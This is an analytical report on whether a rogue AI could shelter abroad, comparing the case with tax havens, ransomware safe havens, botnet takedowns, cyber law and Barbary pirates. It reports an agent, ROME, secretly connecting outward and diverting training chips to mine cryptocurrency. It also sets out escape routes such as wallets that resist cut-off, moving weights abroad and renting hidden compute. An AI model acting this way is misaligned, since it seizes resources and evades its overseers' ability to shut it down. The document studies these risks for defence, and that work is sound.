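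Freysa, an AI agent launched in November 2024, held a pot of cryptocurrency and was instructed never to give it away. Members of the public paid to try to persuade it to hand over the money, and the 482nd attempt succeeded, yielding about $47,000. In 2025, Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude sold goods below cost, gave customers discounts they asked for and invented a payment account, and the shop lost money. Newer models are more capable, but these experiments show that an AI can control money and still fail to keep it.

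An AI agent can acquire money without being given any. Global Drafts reports that ROME, an agent that a team at the Chinese company Alibaba was training, had, without being told to, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the team's chips to mining cryptocurrency. The company's security staff noticed before the researchers did.

If agents of this kind copied themselves, how they shared money would affect how easily anyone could stop them. Qu and colleagues compare copies that share one wallet with copies that each have their own. A developer who holds the key to a shared wallet can cut off funds to every copy at once, and separate wallets remove that point of control. The researchers expect developers to prefer arrangements that pay them a share, so the copies hardest to stop would probably not be the first to appear.

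Cryptocurrency is enough for small purchases, such as renting a server by the hour, where the marketplace wants payment in advance and may not care who the customer is. A landlord who leases out a warehouse for five years wants someone to sue if the rent stops, and an electricity company that builds a 10 MW connection wants a named customer, a deposit and a long contract. Technicians and equipment suppliers also tend to want an employer or buyer they can identify. An AI with a few hundred agents on rented servers could therefore do without a company, but one that wanted its own site would need a legal entity or a human willing to sign the contracts.

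A militia commander renting out an enclave is unlikely to require company registration documents. Having a registered company matters most in countries with reliable courts and electricity, which also have most of the chips.

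## Does business move to the laxest jurisdiction, and can pressure stop it?

Some small states earn much of their income by selling foreigners ways to avoid the rules at home, such as companies with hidden owners or bank accounts concealed from their tax office. Using such services is a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means placing an activity in the country with the laxest rules while serving or affecting other countries. Economists have measured it most thoroughly in offshore finance, which is also a good test of whether pressure works because large states have spent more than 15 years trying to suppress bank secrecy there.

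### Why a small state sells secrecy

A tax haven is a country that attracts foreign money with low taxes, secrecy or both. Suppose a government cuts its tax on company profits from a rate t to a lower rate s. It loses revenue on domestic profits, D, but gains some on the foreign profits, F, that companies now report there. The cut pays for itself if

s × F > (t − s) × D

Cutting taxes to attract foreign profits pays best for small countries because they have less domestic revenue to lose. Suppose a country with $1 billion of domestic profits cuts its tax rate from 25% to 5%. It loses $200 million on those profits, but if foreign companies move $20 billion of profits onto its books, it collects $1 billion from them. The countries those profits came from lose $5 billion, assuming they charge 25%. A country with $1 trillion of domestic profits would lose $200 billion by making the same cut.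 These figures are hypothetical, but companies booked about $1 trillion of profits in tax havens in 2022, according to Tax Journal's *New report proposes billionaire tax*.

Secrecy for individuals works in a similar way. A French bank reports its customers' investment income to the French tax authorities, but for decades a Swiss bank did not. A customer who saved $150,000 a year in tax might pay the Swiss bank an extra $50,000 in fees. Switzerland gained the bank's profits and jobs, while France lost the tax revenue.

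### The treaties of 2009

In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies announced that the era of bank secrecy was over. It threatened sanctions against tax havens that did not sign at least 12 treaties promising to exchange bank information. All the havens agreed within five days and signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, tested this claim with confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics from central banks. The data showed how much money residents of each country kept in the banks of 13 havens, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, in every quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. They could therefore measure how French deposits in Switzerland changed after the French-Swiss treaty, and compare that with the change in deposits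 between pairs of countries that had not signed a treaty.

A treaty between a country and a haven reduced the deposits that the country's residents held there by about 11%. Some of those deposits belonged to multinational companies, which had no reason to react, so if tax evaders owned half, their deposits fell by about 22%. Little of the money returned to the depositors' home countries. The total in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion, and each extra treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits in havens that had no treaty with it by about 1.2%. Deposits in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the international standard, grew by 60% between 2007 and 2011, while deposits in Guernsey, which signed 19, fell by 15%.

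The evaders who held most of the hidden money seem to have left it where it was. They had little to fear, because a treaty let a government request information only about a particular taxpayer it already had good reason to suspect. American authorities made 894 such requests between 2006 and 2010, although a single Swiss bank admitted in 2008 to having more than 19,000 American customers with undeclared accounts.

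The threshold of 12 treaties also encouraged havens to do the minimum. A haven could satisfy the G20 while leaving about 95% of the world's roughly 220 countries and territories without a treaty. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens. One of France's richest people had $160 million in undeclared Swiss accounts, and her wealth manager suggested on tape that she move it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had promised to share information with France.

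The deposit data leave out shares and bonds, which make up about three-quarters of foreigners' wealth in Swiss banks. The data also attribute money to Panama when a French person holds it through a Panamanian shell company.

### Automatic exchange

Johannesen and Zucman's results supported a single agreement covering many countries, and governments soon adopted something close to it. Under the Common Reporting Standard of 2014, banks identify their foreign customers and report their balances and investment income to the local tax authority every year. That authority passes the information to the customer's home country, which does not need to suspect anyone first. The first exchanges took place in 2017, and 125 tax administrations were taking part by 2025.

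*From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026) reviews the results for the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris. Before the reforms, owners failed to report more than 90% of offshore financial wealth. Danish tax records suggest that the new standard closed about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap. The Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 24* estimates that offshore evasion has fallen by a factor of three worldwide. The Observatory also estimates that about a quarter of offshore financial wealth is still untaxed, according to Social Europe's *Global tax evasion*.

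The worldwide figures rely heavily on the Danish ones and are probably optimistic, since Denmark has an unusually capable tax authority. Parrinello also warns that other countries may not do as well. But even a much smaller fall would be better than what the treaties achieved. Most of the money stayed offshore, so the havens kept the business of looking after it but lost much of their ability to hide it.

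Results depended on how strictly each haven enforced the standard. According to a 2023 study that Parrinello cites, strict enforcement increased the return of money to its owners' home countries by up to 73%, while weak enforcement produced no response.

### Why the havens gave in

Switzerland had protected bank secrecy by law since 1934, and complaints from its neighbours had changed little. Its banks were more vulnerable to pressure from the United States, because a bank making payments in dollars usually needs an account at a US bank.

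In 2009 UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, paid American authorities $780 million and gave them the names of some of its customers. Wegelin, the country's oldest private bank, had no American branches and took on some customers UBS had dropped. American prosecutors charged it in 2012 and seized more than $16 million from the account in Connecticut that it used for dollar payments. Wegelin pleaded guilty in 2013 and closed.

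The United States then extended the threat to banks everywhere. Under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, in force since 2014, foreign banks must report their American customers or lose 30% of many payments they receive from the United States. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain wanted the same information about their own residents, and the G20 backed a common standard. Banks were already building systems to report to Washington, so reporting to other governments cost them less.

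Access to dollars was therefore a chokepoint, a service with so few suppliers that they can stop an activity anywhere by denying it. Hardly any bank could do without dollars, though most could survive losing their tax-evading customers. A few large states also made much the same demand at about the same time.

### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force uses a milder kind of pressure against money laundering. It publishes a black list, which in 2025 consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and a longer grey list of countries that have promised to fix weaknesses under its supervision. Grey-listing makes foreign banks more cautious about payments to a country, but it does not forbid anyone to do business there.

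Economists at the International Monetary Fund studied 89 emerging and developing countries and estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of national output on average. A 2016 study of bank payment messages found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments, while the number they sent did not change. But a 2017 study by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no general effect on international bank flows. Listed countries tend to have other problems that deter investors, so it's hard to isolate the effect of the list.

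Pressure of this kind worked on Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people. In the 1990s it licensed some 400 banks that existed only on paper, and Russia's central bank estimated that $70 billion had passed through them in 1998. The task force blacklisted Nauru in 2000, and the US Treasury named it a money-laundering concern in 2002. Nauru abolished the paper banks, and the task force took it off the list in 2005.

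Cambodia left the grey list in February 2023 after completing the reforms the task force had asked for, while scam compounds were spreading across the country. North Korea has been on the black list for more than a decade and still steals billions of dollars. It already has so little legitimate trade that further isolation does it little harm.

### What still escapes

Tax havens report about 40% less wealth under the new standard than researchers estimate they hold, according to Parrinello. Gaps in the rules account for some of the difference.

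| Way around the standard | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Buying property, which the standard does not cover | About 9% of the money that left havens in 2013–2016 went into British real estate, some $45 billion |
| Calling a shell company an active business, whose owners banks need not report | Companies classed as active held about a quarter of the reported wealth in a sample of 16 countries |
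| Leaving the reporting to a small firm, sometimes one the customer controls | In leaked data from one Isle of Man bank, this covered 81% of the wealth of customers from participating countries |
| Buying a second nationality, which can cost as little as $100,000 | Deposits in havens from countries that sell citizenship rose by about 50% after the sales began |

The owners of accounts held through companies are hard to identify even when banks report the accounts. Tax authorities could match to a taxpayer 82–96% of the accounts that individuals held directly. In Denmark and Britain, they could identify the owners of only 60% of the companies whose owners banks should report. The few customers who use companies are the richest. Companies held 3% of the accounts in the sample but 48% of the wealth. Boas, Collin and colleagues, in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy*, collected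 data from 26 countries and found that cross-border wealth was still concentrated in tax havens.

The largest gap in the Common Reporting Standard is the United States, the world's biggest financial centre, which has not joined. It receives information from banks in more than 100 countries and gives less in return. The economists Casi, Spengel and Stage found in 2020 that the standard had reduced foreign deposits in offshore centres by 11.5%, and that the United States seemed to be becoming an attractive alternative. Other countries cannot use the dollar system to put pressure on the United States, because the United States runs it.

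Governments are closing some of the other gaps. By January 2026, 76 countries had committed to exchanging information about cryptocurrency and 26 about property, with the first exchanges due in 2028. Governments have had less success stopping companies from shifting their profits. A 2021 agreement set a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals, but governments have since weakened it.

### An offshore industry for AI?

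Nussbaum (2023), who teaches security studies at the University at Albany, predicts in *Offshore* that AI will follow the same path. He imagines a company that wants to sell misinformation to a political party in a neighbouring country, though its home government forbids such sales. The company sets up a holding company in Bermuda, which licenses a model from an Irish firm, buys training data in a country with weak privacy laws, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. Each step may be legal where it happens, and no single regulator sees the whole operation.

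Nussbaum compares this with the open ship registries of Panama and Liberia. He thinks software will be harder to control, since owners can escape strict rules even with something as huge and easy to track as a ship. His remedies include requiring large technology companies to watch for abuse, as banks must, and setting up cross-border investigative teams. He admits these remedies may not work very well.

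His comparison with money laundering is fair, but the record on bank secrecy is more encouraging. He also does not discuss a weak point in the election scheme. The buyer is a political party in the country that suffers the harm, so the police there can arrest its officials without Bermuda's help. Offshore services are hardest to stop when both the seller and the buyer are beyond the reach of the victim country's police.

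In July 2026, an independent panel set up by the UN General Assembly raised the same concern in its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). The panel warned that pure competition between companies and countries could lead to a race to the bottom, and said that rapid, coordinated action on shared standards could prevent it. The warning is one sentence long, and the report includes no measurements of such a race. The panel's 40 members are scientists and experts serving in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations (2026), and their first full report is due in 2027. The panel found more than 40 types of measure for governing AI, but governments and companies rarely assess their real-world effects. It also cites the UN's trade and development agency, which counted 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, that take no part in the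 main international discussions of AI governance.

Technology executive Bijan Burnard cites the panel's warning in *Who controls data controls the future* (The Korea Times, 2026) and adds that companies running high-risk AI systems are already looking for the most lenient jurisdiction. He names no companies and gives no figures.

### Has AI business moved?

In the clearest case of computing moving because of a rule, the rule concerned electricity and land rather than safety. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Capacity there grew from about 10 MW in 2021 to more than 1,300 MW in 2024, counting planned and unfinished sites. It kept growing after Singapore began approving data centres again in 2022, under stricter conditions. Some Chinese companies similarly rent chips in Southeast Asia because of American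 export controls.

Some AI companies have moved too. Manus, a start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, reportedly in part to deal more easily with American investors and suppliers. But it chose a country with strong courts and police. The largest American developers are still based in California, although the state has had a law on frontier AI since 2025. Most of their engineers live there, and the companies would gain little by leaving if the rules still applied to what they sold in the state. The European Union's AI Act likewise covers companies anywhere in the world that offer AI models or systems in Europe.

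Companies and users can also respond to a law without moving. After the EU's general privacy law took effect in 2018, European companies stored 26% less data in the cloud and used 15% less computing than comparable American ones, according to a study of cloud records by Demirer and three other economists. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month after the privacy regulator objected to how it handled personal data. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, as more Italians used tools that disguised their location.

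These cases suggest that AI companies move for chips, electricity and investors, and that rules influence their choices mainly by affecting access to those things. Few countries had strict safety rules for the most capable models before 2025, so companies have had little reason to move to escape such rules. That may change if governments forbid training runs or releases that would bring in large profits.

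### Which rules need to be international?

*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, uses four factors to judge which areas of AI policy would benefit from international rules. They are whether harm crosses borders, whether the activity can move to a laxer country, whether some governments lack the capacity to act, and whether national rules need to work together. Of the nine areas it assesses, it finds strong benefits for the oversight of computing providers, model evaluation, incident monitoring, risk management, and content provenance (tracing where online material came from). It finds lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, the sources of training data, bias, and chip distribution.

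The result for chips may seem surprising, given how much smuggling goes on. It is possibly because only a few countries make advanced chips, so they can control exports without everyone else's agreement. Computing providers are far more numerous. If one country makes them check their customers, an AI or a criminal can rent from a provider in another, much as tax evaders moved their deposits in 2009.

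### A company seeking lighter rules and an AI avoiding shutdown

A company moves when the money it saves exceeds the cost of leaving its staff, customers and suppliers. It wants to operate openly, so it needs working courts and a good reputation. Governments can influence companies by taxing them, fining them or closing markets to them. Partial compliance still helps, because if two-thirds of companies comply, two-thirds of the problem may disappear.

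A rogue AI needs a place where nobody will switch it off, so how lax a country's AI laws are would be a poor guide to whether it might hide there. A country with no AI law may still have police who would raid a data centre used to attack hospitals, and a country that has copied the EU's AI Act word for word may have nobody to enforce it. Fines would not deter the AI, although they might deter its host or the company renting it servers.

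Competition for legitimate business can create a haven for rogue AI when a country attracts data centres by promising not to ask who their customers are. A rogue AI could then rent machines alongside thousands of ordinary customers, and the government would have a financial reason not to look closely. But the country would be vulnerable to pressure, as the Swiss banks were in 2009, because it would have law-abiding customers to lose.

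Pressure would also have to work faster than it did on the tax havens. Deposits responded to a treaty only after about six months, and three years passed between the agreement on automatic exchange of account information and the first reports. Wealthy people used the delay to buy property. A rogue AI that learned of a coming rule could send its weights abroad within hours, though it would still need chips there.

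## How do cybercriminals stay out of reach of the police?

Cybercrime is the closest precedent for a rogue AI abroad because it also involves hostile software running on foreign servers. The richest evidence is on ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. Ransomware gangs need hosting companies that ignore complaints and a home government that leaves them alone.

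### Servers that ignore complaints

Bulletproof hosting companies charge extra to keep customers online when an ordinary host would close their accounts for spreading malicious software. They ignore complaints and police requests, or forward them to the customer as a warning, and move the customer's files to a new internet address when the old one attracts attention. Many own no data centre, but register companies in several countries and rent machines in ordinary data centres, often in the Netherlands or Germany, whose owners may not know what the machines are for.

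A web host that serves criminals can last for years even in a well-policed country, because prosecutors have to prove that it knew about its customers' crimes. CyberBunker operated from a former military bunker in the German town of Traben-Trarbach. More than 600 officers raided it in September 2019, after an investigation of nearly five years. A court convicted eight people of forming a criminal organisation but cleared them of assisting in some 249,000 crimes by their customers.

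Other companies can act faster than the police. McColo, a Californian web-hosting company, served several of the world's largest spam networks. In November 2008 its internet suppliers disconnected it after a journalist showed them what it was carrying. Worldwide spam fell by about two-thirds overnight and took around four months to recover.

A rogue AI could use bulletproof hosts to store its weights and run fraudulent websites. But these hosts mostly rent out ordinary servers, so the AI would probably have to find AI chips elsewhere.

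### Russia's tacit terms

Russia's constitution forbids the government to extradite its citizens. Many countries have a similar rule, but they usually prosecute the suspect at home. Russia seldom does so when the victims are foreign.

Nobody has published the conditions under which Russia tolerates these gangs, but researchers infer them from how the gangs behave. Much ransomware checks a computer's language settings and shuts itself off if it finds Russian or the language of certain other former Soviet countries. Criminal forums ban attacks on the same region, and those who break the rule risk arrest. In October 2025, Russian police arrested three people suspected of creating Meduza, a password-stealing program, after someone had used it against an institution in the Russian city of Astrakhan.

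The state may also ask criminals for favours. The US Treasury said in 2019 that Maksim Yakubets, the leader of a gang called Evil Corp, had worked for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. British investigators later said that his father-in-law, a former FSB officer, had protected the gang. Both claims come from governments hostile to Russia, but *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes extensive overlap between Russia's criminals and its state hackers.

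A safe haven protects cybercriminals only while they stay in it. In 2014, American agents caught Roman Seleznev, a credit card thief and the son of a Russian member of parliament, while he was on holiday in the Maldives. He received a 27-year sentence. Police could not catch a rogue AI this way, but they might catch its human helpers.

A rogue AI could offer its host country the same terms. Russia's FSB can arrest a hacker who breaks them, but an AI that breaks them may have copies in other countries.

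### The REvil arrests

Russia did act once at America's request. In June 2021 a gang called REvil extorted $11 million from the meat company JBS, and in July it attacked more than a thousand businesses through software made by Kaseya. President Joe Biden pressed Vladimir Putin to intervene. On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had searched 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected members and seized 426 million roubles, about $1 million in foreign cash, and 20 luxury cars.

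Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later. By April a senior Russian security official was saying that the United States had ended the cybersecurity talks. Russian courts eventually convicted eight of the men, mainly over stolen payment card data rather than the attacks on American companies. Four received sentences of up to six years in 2024. The other four received five years in 2025 and were released because of the time they had already spent in custody. By contrast, an American court sentenced Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian who carried out the Kaseya attack, to more than 13 years after Polish police arrested him at the border in 2021.

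The FSB evidently knew where to find the gang, so it had chosen not to act earlier. Many observers suspected that Moscow made the arrests to gain leverage while its troops were massing on Ukraine's border. A country hosting a rogue AI could likewise stop cooperating against it if relations soured over an unrelated matter.

### What takedowns achieved

When a gang's home government won't make arrests, police can still seize the servers the gang rents in other countries. The payment figures below are Chainalysis estimates.

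| Action | Countries | Servers seized or disabled | Time to recovery | Effect on ransom payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, January 2021 | Netherlands, Germany, France, Lithuania, Ukraine, Britain, Canada, United States | Several hundred | About ten months | None visible: $905 million worldwide in 2020, $983 million in 2021 |
| LockBit, February 2024 | Ten, led by Britain | 34 | Five days for a new website, but the gang stayed much weaker | Payments to LockBit fell about 79% in the second half of 2024 |
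| Operation Endgame, three rounds from May 2024 to November 2025 | Germany, France, the Netherlands, the United States and others | More than 1,400 | Five to six months for two of the programs | Hard to separate from the LockBit operation |
| Sanctions on the hosts Zservers, Aeza and Stark Industries, 2025 | United States, Britain, Australia and, for Stark, the European Union | 127, all from Zservers, by Dutch police | Weeks or less for Aeza and Stark | Not measured |

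Emotet was a network of infected computers whose operators sold access to other gangs. Police took over the servers that controlled it and used them to install an update that deleted Emotet from infected machines in April 2021. The operators who were still free rebuilt it that November with help from another criminal network. Operation Endgame targeted similar programs, which criminals use to get ransomware onto computers. Police disabled one of them, Bumblebee, in May 2024, but it was back by October.

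LockBit rented its ransomware to partners, who carried out the attacks and paid it a share of the ransom. British investigators broke into its systems and announced the takedown on its own website, where they greeted partners by username. They also found data from victims who had paid LockBit to delete it. In May they named the Russian they believed to be its leader. The number of active partners fell from 194 to 69. The gang recovered from the seizure of 34 servers in less than a week, but its reputation took far longer to rebuild. A rogue AI working with copies of itself would be less vulnerable to losing its partners' trust, though any human partners might desert it too.

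Worldwide ransom payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024, partly because LockBit declined and a rival, BlackCat, collapsed. Victims also became more willing to refuse to pay. Coveware, a company that negotiates with the gangs, reported that about a quarter of its clients paid in late 2024, compared with 85% in early 2019.

Sanctions make it illegal for suppliers and customers in the sanctioning countries to deal with a host, but the host can rename itself. The United States sanctioned Aeza, a Russian company, in July 2025. Within weeks, Aeza had moved its internet addresses to Hypercore, a British company that the United States and Britain sanctioned that November. Stark Industries, run by two Moldovan brothers, began moving its assets before EU sanctions against it took effect.

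### How Conficker found its masters

The takedown of Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that appeared in late 2008, needed help from more countries than any other takedown. Piscitello, who worked for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's system of names, reconstructs the response in *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010).

The Conficker worm infected Windows computers whose owners had not installed Microsoft's fix for a security flaw. It then switched off automatic updates and security software. Its authors needed a way to send instructions to the infected machines, but defenders could have blocked a single fixed address. Conficker therefore used a formula that gave every machine the same new list of 250 random-looking website names each day. The authors could run the formula too and had to register only one of the names, while defenders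 had to block all 250. The machines accepted only files signed with the authors' secret key, so defenders who controlled an address could count the machines that contacted it but could not order them to delete the worm.

Researchers worked out the formula and began buying the names before the worm's authors could. CircleID (2009) describes how the researchers registered the names through ordinary sellers, which quickly became unworkable. Because two versions of the worm were active, one small security firm was registering 500 names a day, at first with its own money. At $8 a name, that would cost about $1.5 million a year.

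In February 2009 the researchers met ICANN, the FBI and several registries, the organisations that run domain endings such as .com and .org. The registries themselves agreed to block the domain names, and ICANN agreed to resolve any conflict with their contracts. The volunteers became known as the Conficker Working Group, and Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the conviction of Conficker's creators.

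The malware's creators responded within weeks with a new version that, from 1 April, would choose from 50,000 domain names a day, spread over 110 endings. Most of these endings belonged to individual countries, such as .fr for France. SecurityWeek notes that the country registries generally had no formal relationship with ICANN and were often subject to local laws that sometimes hindered blocking. ICANN's staff sent each registry a list of the names to block. Some registries refused to act without a court order, and even a day's delay mattered because the list changed daily. If each of the 110 registries had a 99% chance of blocking its whole list on a given day, the chance that all of them would succeed was about 33%.

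A single missed name would have reached only about 1% of infected machines in a day, because each machine tried just 500 of the 50,000 names. But the new version also let infected machines pass files directly to one another, so the attackers could update a few machines and let the update spread, which no registry could prevent.

The Conficker Working Group mostly succeeded in cutting the worm's creators off from the infected machines. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, report that small errors twice in March 2009 let the creators update some of the machines. On 9 April those machines installed a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50–100. Nearly a million people bought it. In 2011 the FBI and police in several other countries arrested people connected with the fraud, which had taken in $72 million.

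### Why infected machines remained

Cutting off the worm's authors did not remove it from infected machines. Asghari and colleagues analysed infection records from 2009 to 2014 and found nearly a million machines still infected in 2014. In the typical country, the number fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than use of the old Windows versions the worm could attack.

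Several governments had supported national centres that helped internet companies warn infected customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found that the centres had no visible effect on the worm. Wealth and habits mattered more. Countries with high rates of pirated software had peak infection levels about five times those of countries with low rates, after allowing for their general level of computer development. Users of pirated Windows often turn off updates for fear of losing their copy. Two North American internet companies told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others soon caught the worm again. Some companies may also have seen little point in cleaning up a worm that no longer did anything.

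The parts of the job needed cooperation from very different numbers of countries. One team could decode the formula for everyone, and one company could write the repair. Blocking the domain names required nearly every registry to act every day for as long as infected machines remained. Cleaning the machines took work in every country, but each country's progress helped even if its neighbours did nothing. Arresting the people who wrote the malware depended on the few countries where they lived.

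The measure that worked best against Conficker, cutting infected computers off from their instructions, would help least against a rogue AI. An infected computer did little harm without instructions, so defenders could neutralise millions of machines without touching them. A copy of a rogue AI carries its own abilities and would keep working without instructions. Defenders would have to find and remove the running copies, and the Conficker Working Group called removal its biggest failure. However, defenders would have far fewer machines to look for, because most home computers can't run a highly capable model.

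### What the cybercrime treaties allow

The main treaty on cybercrime is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001 and about 80 countries have joined. Members must make it a crime to break into computers, keep a contact point open day and night, and quickly order companies not to delete data that another member's police want. To see the data, police normally have to make a slower formal request, which the host country can refuse if it thinks helping would harm its sovereignty or security. The convention lets police open data stored abroad without asking the host country only if the data is public or someone with lawful authority over it consents, and it gives them no right to break into computers there. Russia objected even to the consent rule and never joined.

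Russia promoted a United Nations treaty as an alternative to the Budapest Convention. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and about 70 governments signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including Russia, China and Britain. It takes effect only after 40 ratifications. Members would have to help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime punishable by at least four years in prison. A country that refuses to extradite someone because they are its citizen would have to refer the case to its own prosecutors, as the Budapest Convention already requires. Human rights groups fear that repressive governments will use the treaty to get data about their critics.

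Both treaties could help against a rogue AI, since police can request data about an attack before they know who or what is behind it. But a host country can still refuse, and the UN treaty bars members from using police powers on one another's territory.

### May a state break into a foreign server?

If the host won't help, the victim's government may consider shutting the server down over the internet. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts governments' views on the legality of this into three groups. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised entry into a computer on another state's territory violates its sovereignty. Most Western states and the *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study by legal experts, hold that the entry must also have some effect, such as physical damage, a loss of function or interference with government work. Britain does not accept that a separate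 rule of sovereignty yet exists in cyberspace and relies on the ban on coercive intervention, while the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

If police copy a rogue AI's records from a foreign server without disturbing it, they have broken international law on the French view, but probably not on the *Tallinn Manual*'s view. If they disable the server, they have probably broken the law on both views, because the server no longer works. On the British view, they have broken it only if they coerced the host state in matters it may decide for itself, which would be difficult to argue if they had merely deleted a criminal's program.

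A state may have a legal excuse for an otherwise unlawful intrusion. It can respond to another state's breach of international law with countermeasures, which would otherwise be illegal, but a state that unknowingly hosts the AI may have committed no breach. A state can also plead necessity if it faces a grave and imminent peril, though Kurosaki calls this exception narrow and contested. An AI disrupting hospitals would fit the exception better than the hidden data theft he considers.

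Kurosaki argues that AI is pushing the law towards the French view. Stealing a model's weights leaves the owner's computers working normally, so states that want to call such theft illegal need a rule against entry itself. But that rule would also make it harder to act lawfully against a rogue AI on a foreign server.

Police have sometimes acted on computers outside their own countries. In August 2023 the FBI and several European forces took over QakBot, a network of more than 700,000 infected computers, about 200,000 of them in the United States, and sent the machines a program that removed the malware. An American warrant gives the FBI no authority abroad, but few if any governments publicly objected. They had little reason to, because the FBI was helping their citizens. A government that was deliberately sheltering a rogue AI would probably react differently. The FBI's September 2026 strategy,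 summarised in Mondaq's *Declassified*, includes a programme for court-approved remote surveillance and disruption.

### Hiring companies to do it

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that lets private American companies break into foreign criminals' computers on the government's behalf. The White House says Americans reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cybercrime in 2025 (Help Net Security, *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks*, 2026).

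The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) covers both secret surveillance and operations that disrupt or destroy systems. Companies can propose targets, but two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must approve each operation in writing. They may not approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to a use of force under international law. The departments can require a company to put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. A company that finds it has hit an American's computer by mistake must stop and report it.

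The memorandum excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or work wholly under its direction. Officials must assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. CSIS reads the exclusion as covering all state-associated groups, but the wording is narrower. Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher (2026), in *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, consider the definition broad enough to include criminals who receive state support. A Russian gang that the Kremlin merely tolerates would therefore be a lawful target under the programme. CSIS warns that establishing a group's links to a state could take months, by which time the chance to act may have passed.

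The public text requires operations to respect America's international obligations but does not mention asking the host country's permission. Mondaq's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that many of these intrusions remain illegal in the United States and elsewhere. Employees who take part might therefore risk arrest when they travel, as Russian hackers do. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives of companies able to act on a large scale will accept such poorly defined risks. CSIS wants Congress to give participants legal protection for a year and suggests a pilot programme, such as one to seize criminals' cryptocurrency. An opinion article in Fair Observer warns that other states will copy the American model and that nobody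 will be accountable for the results.

Detailed procedures were due by 11 October. Four days later, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the government was still preparing to appoint the programme's leaders and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies.

The memorandum covers any "foreign group" that commits cybercrime against Americans, so a company could act against a rogue AI that worked through a human gang. It does not mention AI systems as targets, and a rogue AI with no human partners might not count as a group. An AI that had escaped from a Californian developer might also not count as foreign. The president could change the definition quickly, but each operation would still need written approval.

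## How were pirate havens closed?

Long before the United States began licensing companies to hack foreign criminals, governments licensed private crews to raid foreign ships. Rulers on the Barbary Coast of North Africa lived partly on such raids for about three centuries. The pirates who hijacked ships off Somalia from 2005 had no licence, but they too depended on people ashore who protected them for a share of the money. In both cases the victims included countries with far stronger navies.

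### Raiding as government revenue

Algiers, Tunis and Tripoli were provinces of the Ottoman Empire that largely governed themselves, and Morocco was an independent kingdom. Their raiders, called corsairs, sailed with their ruler's permission and gave him a share of what they took. They sold the cargo and enslaved the crew and passengers unless somebody paid a ransom. The historian Robert Davis estimated that the corsairs enslaved 1 to 1.25 million Europeans between 1530 and 1780. Other historians think this is too high, because he had to extrapolate from scattered counts.

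The rulers also sold protection. If a foreign government signed a treaty and made an initial payment, often followed by yearly ones, the corsairs would leave its ships alone. Some governments paid in cannon, gunpowder and timber, which equipped the corsairs for their next voyage. A ruler at peace with every country had no ships left to seize, so he had a reason to quarrel occasionally with one of the weaker governments that paid him.

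The ruler of Algiers could sell countries protection for their ships because he could punish captains who seized them. A government that sheltered a rogue AI might try to sell protection from it, but buyers would have less reason to trust the offer because the government could not make the AI spare them.

### Why stronger navies tolerated the corsairs

By the end of the 1600s, Britain, France and the Netherlands had used force or payments to get fairly reliable treaties with the Barbary states. After that, the corsairs mainly took ships from weaker countries, whose merchants competed with British, French and Dutch merchants. In 1783 the British politician Lord Sheffield wrote that the Barbary states were useful to the great maritime powers, since small Italian states would otherwise carry more of the Mediterranean's trade. Benjamin Franklin had heard London merchants joke that if Algiers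 did not exist, England ought to build it.

American ships lost British protection when the United States became independent. In 1786 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, proposed a permanent joint patrol. Each victim country would contribute ships or money, and a council of ambassadors would direct the patrol. By his later account, Portugal, Naples, Venice, Denmark and Sweden were interested. But Congress couldn't raise the American contribution, and the plan lapsed.

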